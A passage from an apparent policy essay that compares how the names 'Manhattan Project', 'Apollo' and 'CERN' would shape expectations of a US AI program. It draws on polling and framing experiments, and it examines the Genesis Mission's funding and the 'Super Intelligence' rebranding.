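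Published commentary can't settle what Chinese leaders privately believe. Stalin played down the atomic bomb in public while hurrying to build one, and Chinese leaders could likewise appear calm about an American AI program while worrying in private. Secret budgets, orders to laboratories and instructions to spies would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see these until decades later.

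## What each name leads people at home to expect

The name of an American AI program could matter more to voters at home than to foreign governments such as China's, at least until the program has produced something that people can judge. Foreign governments have analysts and spies who can find out what the program does, while most American voters will hear its name and perhaps its cost, and few will read the law that creates it.

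Someone who knew the history might expect the following from each name. The two lengths of time come from Levin and Maas.

| | "Manhattan Project" | "Apollo" | "CERN" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Officials say nothing until they succeed | Officials announce the goal and the budget, and everyone sees the failures | Scientists publish what they find |
| Timeline | About three and a half years | Eight years at most | No end date |
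| Purpose | A weapon, before an enemy has one | A national achievement, before a rival manages it | Knowledge that the members share |

Most people don't know the history behind these names that well. In July 1999, thirty years after the first Moon landing, Gallup found that only half of Americans could name Neil Armstrong as the first person to walk on the Moon, and 5% knew that twelve people had done it. CERN is probably even less familiar to most Americans. A voter may get little more from a name than an impression of danger, pride or science, while a Senate aide or a physicist may expect something quite specific.

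### Secrecy

People who support a "Manhattan Project" for AI have little reason to complain when officials refuse to answer questions. Congress funded the original while knowing almost nothing about it, and legislators who voted for a new one might accept a classified budget that they would reject for highways. If the program were called Apollo, legislators could point out that NASA published its budget and deadline. Researchers who joined a "CERN" for AI would expect to publish their work, although the most detailed plans for one would keep the most powerful models closed.

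An engineer offered a job on a Manhattan Project would ask whether she needed a security clearance, whether her foreign colleagues could join, and whether she could ever talk about the work. But Levin and Maas point out that a government could secretly support private companies at many sites. She would then keep her employer and her workplace, and her neighbors would see no fenced site. An AI program could be as secret as Los Alamos without the signs people associate with the name "Manhattan", though its largest data centers would be hard to hide.

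Americans seem to want outsiders to check AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey done with SCSP, the Washington group that recommended moonshots for AGI. In it, 72% said independent experts should test the safety of AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. When asked to choose, 80% would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% would put speed first.

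Chessen and Martell, who expect a secret program to lose the public's trust, could cite these answers. But Gallup asked about AI in general, not a national program, and didn't mention that outside testers might leak secrets to a rival. Some respondents might accept a secret project if they thought the country was in danger.

### Timelines

The names "Manhattan" and "Apollo" both suggest that enough money will produce a result by a certain date. Levin and Maas explain that a crash program works only during the *runway*, their term for the period after scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and defined the remaining problems clearly enough for engineers to solve them. They write that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet divided the problem into parts,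 such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives, so nobody would have known what to buy.

A problem has a larger *surface area* when more people can usefully work on it at once. Some work can't be divided, and adding physicists won't speed up a project that depends on an idea none of them has had yet. More money speeds up the work once the problem has many separate parts.

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities for AGI. The field might still need basic discoveries before a large project could build it, which they thought in 2020 was the most likely case. Developers might already be able to reach AGI just by making existing systems larger. Or a single cheap discovery might suddenly turn existing technology into AGI. An open-ended research institute like CERN suits the first case, and a crash program suits the second. In the third, a huge budget would make little difference. A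 government that promises a Manhattan Project implies to its citizens that the second case is true, whether or not its scientists believe it.

The paper lists six kinds of evidence that would show a field was near the runway. Several have changed a great deal since 2020.

| Evidence of a runway | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A list of smaller problems that would add up to AGI | Missing. Researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI |
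| A known relationship between resources and results | Partial. Scaling laws predict how a model's errors fall, but not what it will be able to do |
| Progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent | Mostly present. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips |
| Several ways around each obstacle | Partial. Many companies are at work, but Juijn and colleagues think they copy one another |
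| Quick results from experiments | Present for software, but not for systems that must learn slowly in the physical world |
| Unusual behavior by people with inside knowledge | Strong for companies, which raise far more than in 2020, and mixed for governments, which talk about racing but spend much less |

AI is much closer to a runway than it was in 2020, but it still lacks the list of parts that the Army had in 1942. Companies have made rapid progress without one, but Congress would need such a list to tell how much work is left.

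The companies' behavior is strong evidence, but investors can be wrong. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what we would now call AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency wrongly believed it was on the runway. Today's companies have better grounds for confidence because millions of people already use their products.

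Private investment has also reduced how much a crash program could add. Levin and Maas thought a sprint would need ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which only a few rich governments could afford. But private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, by Stanford's count, while a program that took the same share of GDP as Manhattan or Apollo at its peak would cost about $122 billion a year. Suppose only a tenth of the private money, about $29 billion, went toward AGI. A $122 billion public program would then be about four times as large as the private effort. A program ten times as large as the private effort would cost $286 billion a year, more than twice the share of GDP that either original project took at its peak. If more of the private money went toward AGI, a public program would add even less by comparison.

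A "Manhattan Project" that began in 2027 would be due around 2030 and an "Apollo" by 2035, if each kept to its namesake's schedule. Voters could reasonably call either a failure if it missed its deadline, even if the science was going well. A "CERN" has no such deadline, which protects researchers from pressure to rush but gives a budget committee no reason to fund it this year rather than next.

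The name could also mislead the officials who chose it, because a president who announces a Manhattan Project is more or less saying that enough money would let the country sprint to AGI. Levin and Maas expect governments to keep asking whether that is true, and to go on cooperating as long as the answer is no. Once the answer seems to be yes, officials will suspect that rivals have noticed too, and may start immediately even if they aren't sure about the science.

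### Purpose

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the share depends on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 37% chose 10 while 72% chose at least 6. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults that June and found that 43% thought American leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Pew's first two groups total 77%, close to RAND's 72% and to the 79% in the Gallup survey who thought it important to have more advanced AI than other countries. A politician could cite these polls to claim either that three quarters of Americans want to win or that fewer than half care very much.

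The survey answers don't fully support RAND's conclusion that the public broadly agrees with the White House that the country is in a race it must win. People can want the United States to lead without wanting a crash program, and in the Gallup survey most preferred safety rules to speed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, nearly three quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns against an AGI race, so its poll deserves some caution, but Gallup's partner has no such aim and the results are similar.

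RAND found that people who said they knew more about AI rated American leadership in it as more important, but weren't more worried about China taking the lead. RAND suggests that interest in AI leadership comes largely from the technology's promise, while worry about China comes from a broader rivalry. If that is right, the Apollo name might appeal to people who are hopeful about AI, and the Manhattan name to people who are worried about China and may know little about AI.

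Many Americans think their country is behind in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced and only 12% said the United States was, although the best American models were slightly ahead in March. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that 15% were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, whereas nearly half of Americans in 1965 thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is rough because the AI question was about the future and the space question was about the present. Still, Americans who think their country is losing could be receptive to the name Manhattan, which comes from a war in which American scientists feared the same thing.

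Talk of a foreign weapon seems to change people's minds. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48% opposed it. When asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Concern about a foreign weapon was also the reasoning behind the original Manhattan Project. But the 14-point gain came from a claim about what other countries had done, which a name can only suggest.

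The Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence* found more support for statements about AI serving technical progress than for statements that treat AI as a goal for civilization. Only 18% disagreed with a passage about AI speeding up science. This seems closer to support for a CERN than for a Manhattan Project, though it also seems to fit the Genesis Mission, which uses the Manhattan name for scientific work.

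A name could also divide the public by party. In Pew's survey 54% of Republicans thought American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap between people over 65 (56%) and people under 30 (26%) was even larger. Gallup asked whom the United States should work with, and 42% chose a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% a few close allies and 14% nobody. Democrats chose the broad coalition more often than Republicans, by 58% to 30%. So "Manhattan" might please Republicans and "CERN" Democrats, which would be a problem for any program that had to outlast one president. Gallup's question did not cover whether to include China.

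### How Americans saw Apollo at the time

Apollo inspired little public enthusiasm in the 1960s, though people who propose an Apollo program for AI may hope for the enthusiasm they associate with the Moon landing. In *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (2003), Launius, a space historian at the Smithsonian, found that 45% to 60% of Americans thought throughout the decade that the government was spending too much on space. A majority said that Apollo was worth its cost only once, in July 1969, when 53% did. Pessimists Archive's *Most Americans Opposed the Moon Landing* (2025), Good Morning America and a second essay in The New Atlantis describe polls with similar results.

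| Date | What pollsters asked about | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Kennedy's plan for a Moon landing | 33% for, 58% against | Pessimists Archive |
| 1964 | Going "all out to beat the Russians" to the Moon | 26% for, 66% "not too important" | The New Atlantis |
| 1965 | Doing everything possible to be first, regardless of cost | 39% for | Gallup |
| July 1967 | The effort to reach the Moon | 43% for, 46% against | Good Morning America |
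| July 1969 | Whether Apollo was worth its cost | 53% yes | Launius |
| April 1970 | Whether the landing was worth $4 billion a year for nine years | 39% yes, 56% no | The New Atlantis |

The race with the Soviet Union doesn't seem to have excited the public much. In a 1965 poll, 4% of people put reaching the Moon before Russia among their top three priorities for the government. The New Atlantis also compares answers from 1965 and 1967 on whether the space program was worth its cost and whether people would continue it if the Russians weren't in space. The comparison suggests that the rivalry raised support slightly, but it is weak evidence because only the first question mentioned the $4 billion a year.

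In a 2003 survey, support for a new Moon program was 22 points lower when the question included the words "spending billions of dollars", according to KEYT, a California television station. A government that announced an Apollo program for AI would also have to say that it would spend billions, and opponents would repeat the figure.

Apollo became more popular after the country had finished paying for it. By the fiftieth anniversary of the landing, 64% of Americans thought the space program's benefits had justified its costs. A politician who uses the name today is relying on a reputation the program didn't have while taxpayers were funding it. Congress funded Apollo anyway, and Launius thinks it did so because of Cold War politics rather than public demand. An AI program might also be funded without majority support, in which case its name would matter mostly to the members of Congress who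 vote on the budget.

### What experiments on wording have found

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that describes the same AI program under each of the three names. The closest experiments varied the description of AI itself or of the rivalry with China.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of these in a survey they published in 2019, at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design, and GovAI's *Appendix C* gives a sample of 2,000. Every respondent read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read one of three short news articles:

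- A National Security Council official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all people.

The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's article and the official's, which resembles the usual case for a Manhattan Project, had little effect.

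The experiment tested three articles on two questions, which makes six comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the result for Musk's warning needs repeating. The experiment also can't show how the words "arms race" affect people, because the comparison group read them too. Its more useful finding may be that most respondents mildly agreed with both policies, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Many voters apparently don't see a race and a shared laboratory as opposites, as advocates do.

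*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested much shorter messages on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read a "social progress" sentence, which said that AI could improve lives and solve many problems. A second read a "Pandora's box" sentence, which said that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both and a fourth read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 to 4.

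Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.50 among those who read neither sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. The hopeful and frightening groups differed by 0.17 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who read neither sentence, but those gaps were only about 0.1 standard deviations. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 1,570 people in each group, three times as many as the study had.

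Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures, which had no clear effect alone but did affect support when combined with the sentences. Support ranged from 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful sentence with Siri and Alexa to 2.22 among those who saw the frightening one with robots from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Newspapers rarely print a program's name alone, so "Manhattan Project" beside a mushroom cloud might have an effect that neither the name nor the picture has by itself.

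Longer messages have stronger effects. In May 2024 American researchers surveyed 3,165 people, some of whom read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. On a 1-to-7 scale, the article on benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the one on risks lowered it by 0.67. The article on risks also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the one on benefits had no significant effect. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't do the same in the comparison group, so the remaining readers were probably more patient than that group. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two articles, whose readers ended up about 0.9 points apart in their support for developing AI.

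In that experiment, bad news had nearly three times the effect of good news. If names work the same way, a frightening name would lose more support than a hopeful one would gain. But an article about dangerous AI makes people want to slow down, while a name that stirs fear of China might make them want to hurry.

A hopeful message can also affect what people want the government to do. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans and found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment raised support for subsidies and lowered support for regulation. Opinion changed less in an April 2023 poll of Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, where 58% supported the pause after a plain question, 61% after an argument in favor and 60% after arguments on both sides.

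Two pilot experiments came closest to testing views on the choice between a race and a joint project like CERN. In the first, 39 Americans were asked whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. In the second, 40 imagined being president and decided whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither significantly changed people's views on international cooperation, but those views were already very favorable. Average agreement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race was between 5.6 and 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7.

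This is encouraging for supporters of a CERN-style AI project, but nobody told the participants what a joint project would cost or which secrets it would share. People tend to agree that no single country should control anything so important. The averages were also so high that the exercises had little room to raise them, and groups of about 20 were too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

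All of these experiments showed people a message once, whereas a program's name appears in the news for years. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied how often the news described AI as a competition, using phrases such as "arms race" and "Sputnik moment". It searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. The number of articles that described AI this way grew, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most writers used the idea to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department.

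The count ended five years before the commission proposed a Manhattan Project, so the pattern may have changed. The count still suggests that ordinary readers would hear a name mostly from people who want something from the program, but also from its critics. In Bingaman's experiment, people who read both sentences had views between those of the other two groups, though not significantly different from either.

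### How to test the names

An experiment on the names themselves would be fairly cheap. Everyone would read the same paragraph, saying for example that the government will spend $100 billion a year to develop AGI and that companies will do most of the work. One group would read that this was a Manhattan Project for AI, another an Apollo program and another a CERN, while the last would read no name. The researchers would then ask:

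- how much of the program's budget and results people expect the government to publish;
- when they expect it to succeed, and how long they would pay for it without success;
- whether its main purpose is a weapon, a national achievement or shared knowledge;
- whether they support it, and what they know about the original project.

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. A common formula for comparing two groups is *n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*², where *n* is the number of people in each group and *d* is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people per group. With 20 per group, as in the pilots, the smallest difference the experiment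 could reliably detect is about 0.9, five times what Bingaman's sentences produced.

Four groups of 390 make 1,560 people. But four groups allow six comparisons between pairs, and a stricter standard to prevent false positives would raise the number to about 605 per group, or 2,420 in all. Pollsters often survey that many people.

Half of each group could also read some facts about the program, such as who would control it and whether its budget was secret. If the name made a difference only to people who hadn't read the facts, those who think the program matters more than its name would be right, at least about voters. This would take a larger sample, with about 3,100 people for just two names to show that the facts reduced the gap between them by 0.2 standard deviations.

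"A CERN for AI" may mean nothing to someone who has never heard of CERN, so the wording needs care. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), whose research included 8,255 Americans, describes a sensible way to choose it. The researchers decided what each message had to achieve, collected possible metaphors and other frames, and asked an advisory group to criticize them before testing any on the public.

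Voters are the easiest people to test, but they may not be the most important. There are enough AI researchers for a similar experiment, in which they could say whether they would take a job in the program and what they would expect to publish. Congress has only 535 voting members, so even a test of all of them would have too few people in each group to detect a small effect. It might be better to read transcripts of hearings on programs that already use one of these names and see whether legislators ask about enemies, deadlines or discoveries.

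## How the Genesis Mission compares with the Manhattan Project it invokes

The Genesis Mission is the main real example of a government announcing a national AI program in these terms. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with *Executive Order 14363* (2025), in which he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He credited the Manhattan Project with helping to win World War II and laying the foundation for the Energy Department, which runs Genesis. He also described the United States as racing for dominance in AI.

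Trump compared the two programs' urgency and ambition and didn't promise secrecy or a weapon. Other officials brought in Apollo from the start. On launch day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Fox News that Genesis was the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project", as McKenzie reported. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had earlier called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", named both projects. So did his chief of staff, Carl Coe, who said in June 2026 that Genesis was "on par with" them, according to MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026). These officials seem to use both names to mean a very large national effort.

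### What Trump ordered

Genesis is a program for using AI in science, and Trump's order doesn't mention AGI. It told the Energy Department to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that would give researchers supercomputers, government data and AI models. They would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that could test hypotheses and run experiments, carrying out a series of steps on their own.

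Trump gave the energy secretary these deadlines, counted from the day he signed:

- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance;
- 90 days to find out which federal computers the program could use;
- 120 days to choose the first data and models, and to plan how to add more securely;
- 240 days to review the laboratories where robots could run experiments;
- 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge;
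- a year to report on progress, and another report every year after that.

This schedule is fast for a government department, but it covers only preparation and sets no deadline for a scientific result.

The department published 26 challenges in February 2026 and showed the platform on 22 July, a month before the 270 days ran out. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the audience waited through several delays and then watched a recorded video, which disappointed some of them. In the video, a researcher logs in, picks an AI model and starts work without going through a purchasing process. Staff at Oak Ridge, where the Army once enriched uranium for the bomb, had spent months on the login system. It was far from a scientific breakthrough, but it solved a problem for researchers, since the laboratories and companies all had their own accounts and rules.

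Trump also told the department to vet everyone who used the platform and to follow the rules on classified information and exports of sensitive technology. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the program. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he said his teams simulate AI attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses. But the day after the launch, he and the physicist Kathryn Moler had argued in *Science* that researchers who use AI must open their data, methods and code to public scrutiny. The two positions are compatible if most of the work isn't sensitive. Mapping underground heat, for example, requires much less secrecy than testing materials for warheads.

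The order provided no money. Trump made six of its tasks, including demonstrating the platform, "subject to available appropriations", so agencies had to use existing funds or ask Congress for more. He also claimed no new powers over companies, whereas the U.S.-China commission had wanted a top priority rating for AI purchases.

### Where the research money went

The Energy Department chose its research teams through an open competition. In June Coe expected to fund about 50 of some 5,000 applications. In July Wright announced 278 winners from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The department had allocated $250 million to them, or about $900,000 each on average. The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run.

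The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) breaks down the projects by who leads them and who takes part. It also says the department may still withdraw an award while negotiating its terms.

| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
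| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 13 |
| Others | 0 | 14 |

Universities lead 60% of the projects, and some lead several. Companies are the largest group of participants, partly because the department required every large team to have a private partner, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. The Army brought the bomb's designers together at Los Alamos, while the Energy Department has spread its money over 342 institutions. That spread may help Genesis in Congress, as the spread of NASA's facilities across the South helped the space program. It also means no single problem gets most of the money or the best people.

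In October the department added 12 larger grants worth $159 million, along with six smaller ones, and put the first year's total at 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of the larger grants will help a fusion company simulate its demonstration reactor, and another will speed up calculations about the particles inside atomic nuclei. If the $159 million doesn't overlap with July's $250 million, they total about $409 million. The Manhattan Project cost more than 50 times that in 2008 dollars.

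### Pledges and appropriations

The totals officials announce are much larger. In July federal agencies committed more than $5 billion, and the number of challenges rose to 33. The White House said that agencies would contribute data and research facilities as well as grants, and its announcement didn't separate new money from money they would have spent anyway. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that, as part of this total, the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, and the National Science Foundation announced more than $400 million for 20 sites where researchers can run experiments.

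On 8 October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion at a White House summit called "Science: A New Golden Age". MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chip company AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, which laboratories can't use to pay staff. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* adds that it is unclear how companies will reserve computers for scientists when paying customers want them too.

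At the summit Trump gave medals to several technology executives, and Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) pointed out that the recipients had given money to Trump or to Republican causes. The magazine, a critic of the administration, argues that Trump is replacing research institutions with companies while he cuts federal funding for work on chronic disease and climate change. Its charge about motives is hard to prove, but the cuts matter to any comparison with the 1940s or 1960s because the government can announce billions of dollars for a program while the country's total spending on public research falls.

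Congress has been much less generous than the agencies and companies. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In November 2026 the Senate's draft allowed at most about $468 million for Genesis work in three of the department's offices. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would take about $122 billion a year, some 260 times the Senate's figure. CERN's members together pay more than twice that figure each year.

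Gil told FedScoop that a shortage of money was holding the program back. He has given legislators demonstrations and technical advice for months, and called Congress the biggest priority in his life. Unlike the legislators who funded the bomb, those of 2026 could examine the program and decline to fund it in full. The Manhattan name evidently wasn't enough to persuade them, though they might have offered even less to a program with a plainer name.

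### Which original it resembles

| | Genesis Mission | Closest original |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Public goals, teams and grants, with vetted users and some classified data | Apollo |
| Control | A civilian department, though companies supply many of the AI models | Apollo |
| Purpose | Faster research in energy, health, materials and many other fields, including some weapons work | CERN, apart from the weapons |
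| Membership | American institutions that win grants or join as partners, and other countries by separate agreement | Apollo |
| Finish line | Twice the output from American research, within five or ten years | CERN |

Apollo is the closest of the three, but only loosely similar. NASA had one goal and designed its program around it, while Genesis has 33 challenges and relies on AI built by others. The energy research of the 1970s is a better match because it also had many aims and depended on private companies.

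The weapons work is the strongest link to the Manhattan Project. Of the 18 challenges that the White House described in July, three concern nuclear weapons. They aim to speed up the design and testing of weapon parts, qualify new materials for the nuclear arsenal, and trace nuclear material and bomb debris to their source. The military's share of the money may be larger, at roughly 30% if both years of the Defense Department's planned spending count toward the $5 billion. Foreign officials might reasonably ask what else the platform will do, although most of the Chinese commentary on Genesis has been about science and technological leadership.

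Foreign partners can take part, but the order gives no foreign government a vote. Trump told Kratsios to look for international collaboration where appropriate, and Coe mentioned a five-year, $1 billion partnership with Japan. In September 2026 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that could hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. He was talking about governance rather than a shared laboratory, but his position leaves little room for an institution like CERN's Council.

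The comparison is weakest on how to tell when the program has succeeded. The department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, while Coe said in June that the country could double the output of its trillion-dollar annual research spending in five years. Both targets are hard to check. If AI helped scientists write twice as many papers, officials could claim success even if nobody had learned twice as much. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", which would end around 2035, but a legislator who assumed it would take as long as the Manhattan Project would expect results by mid-2029.

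### Whether it is an AGI project

Gil has complained that people focus too much on the AI in Genesis. "It's AI for something," he said in February, and compared it to a new scientific instrument. That makes Genesis quite different from the program the U.S.-China commission recommended, which would have raced to acquire AGI.

Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The title treats Manhattan and Apollo as one kind of project and defines it by its goal, AGI, without mentioning whether the work is secret or public. Genesis wouldn't fit that description, since it applies AI to other sciences, and its budget is far smaller than Manhattan's or Apollo's.

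On 30 October 2025, less than four weeks before Trump launched Genesis, the 89 forecasters' combined estimate for when a government would start a crash program was 22 November 2027. The question was still open nine months after Trump announced Stargate, the private plan for huge data centers, so a president's backing for a large company project apparently wasn't enough to resolve it. Forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave only an 11.2% chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project. The two forecasts are consistent if people expected a government to start a crash program soon but a company to reach AGI first, though different people may have answered each question.

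### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

Officials have changed how they describe Genesis faster than they have changed the program. Neither the White House nor the Energy Department mentioned the Manhattan Project in its written announcement of July 2026. Kratsios spoke more generally of achievements "born of national mobilizations". In October he compared the summit to the rebuilding of federal research after the Second World War, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push*. The postwar comparison may fit better, because Genesis mostly changes how the government pays for and shares scientific work.

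On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in most official writing. His reasons were largely domestic. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he had told the UN a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* says the change was an attempt to improve AI's reputation with voters worried about jobs and electricity prices. The article cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data center in their community.

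The new term, SI, covers the same technologies that the law already called artificial intelligence, and agencies didn't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI. Within ten days the Energy Department was using "SI" in its descriptions of Genesis grants, while the project titles still used "AI". One geothermal project, the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization, will now "establish an SI platform". In late October the White House website still linked to both AI.gov and SI.gov.

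The White House's site for the new term, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with the slogan "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." But the site presents Genesis, a science program, as the flagship of the effort, and its other programs include AI lessons for schools and a competition for students. Someone who read only the slogan could wrongly think that the government had begun the race the commission wanted.

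Trump has also used the term for a body that regulates rather than builds. On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI's risks. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its members include the vice president and the defense secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science council to study attacks on computer networks and infrastructure, biological threats, and loss of control over AI models, although its name and membership suggest a military program, as RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports.

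Clayton wants people to see the government as "the cop on the beat". In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says companies are responsible when their AI systems break into websites, and that the task force is considering whether to make them report such incidents. A foreign analyst would learn more from those plans than from the word "Force", though it may matter that the country's intelligence chief is in charge of them.

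The term "Super Intelligence" may not last. In November the Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence task force to protect American AI from foreign interference and fraud, two days after Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. Novak, who is openly hostile to Trump, predicts in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that companies will drop the term once they no longer need his favor. The new Congress will decide whether to write the term into law and how much to spend on Genesis. Gil has been making his case to members of both parties.
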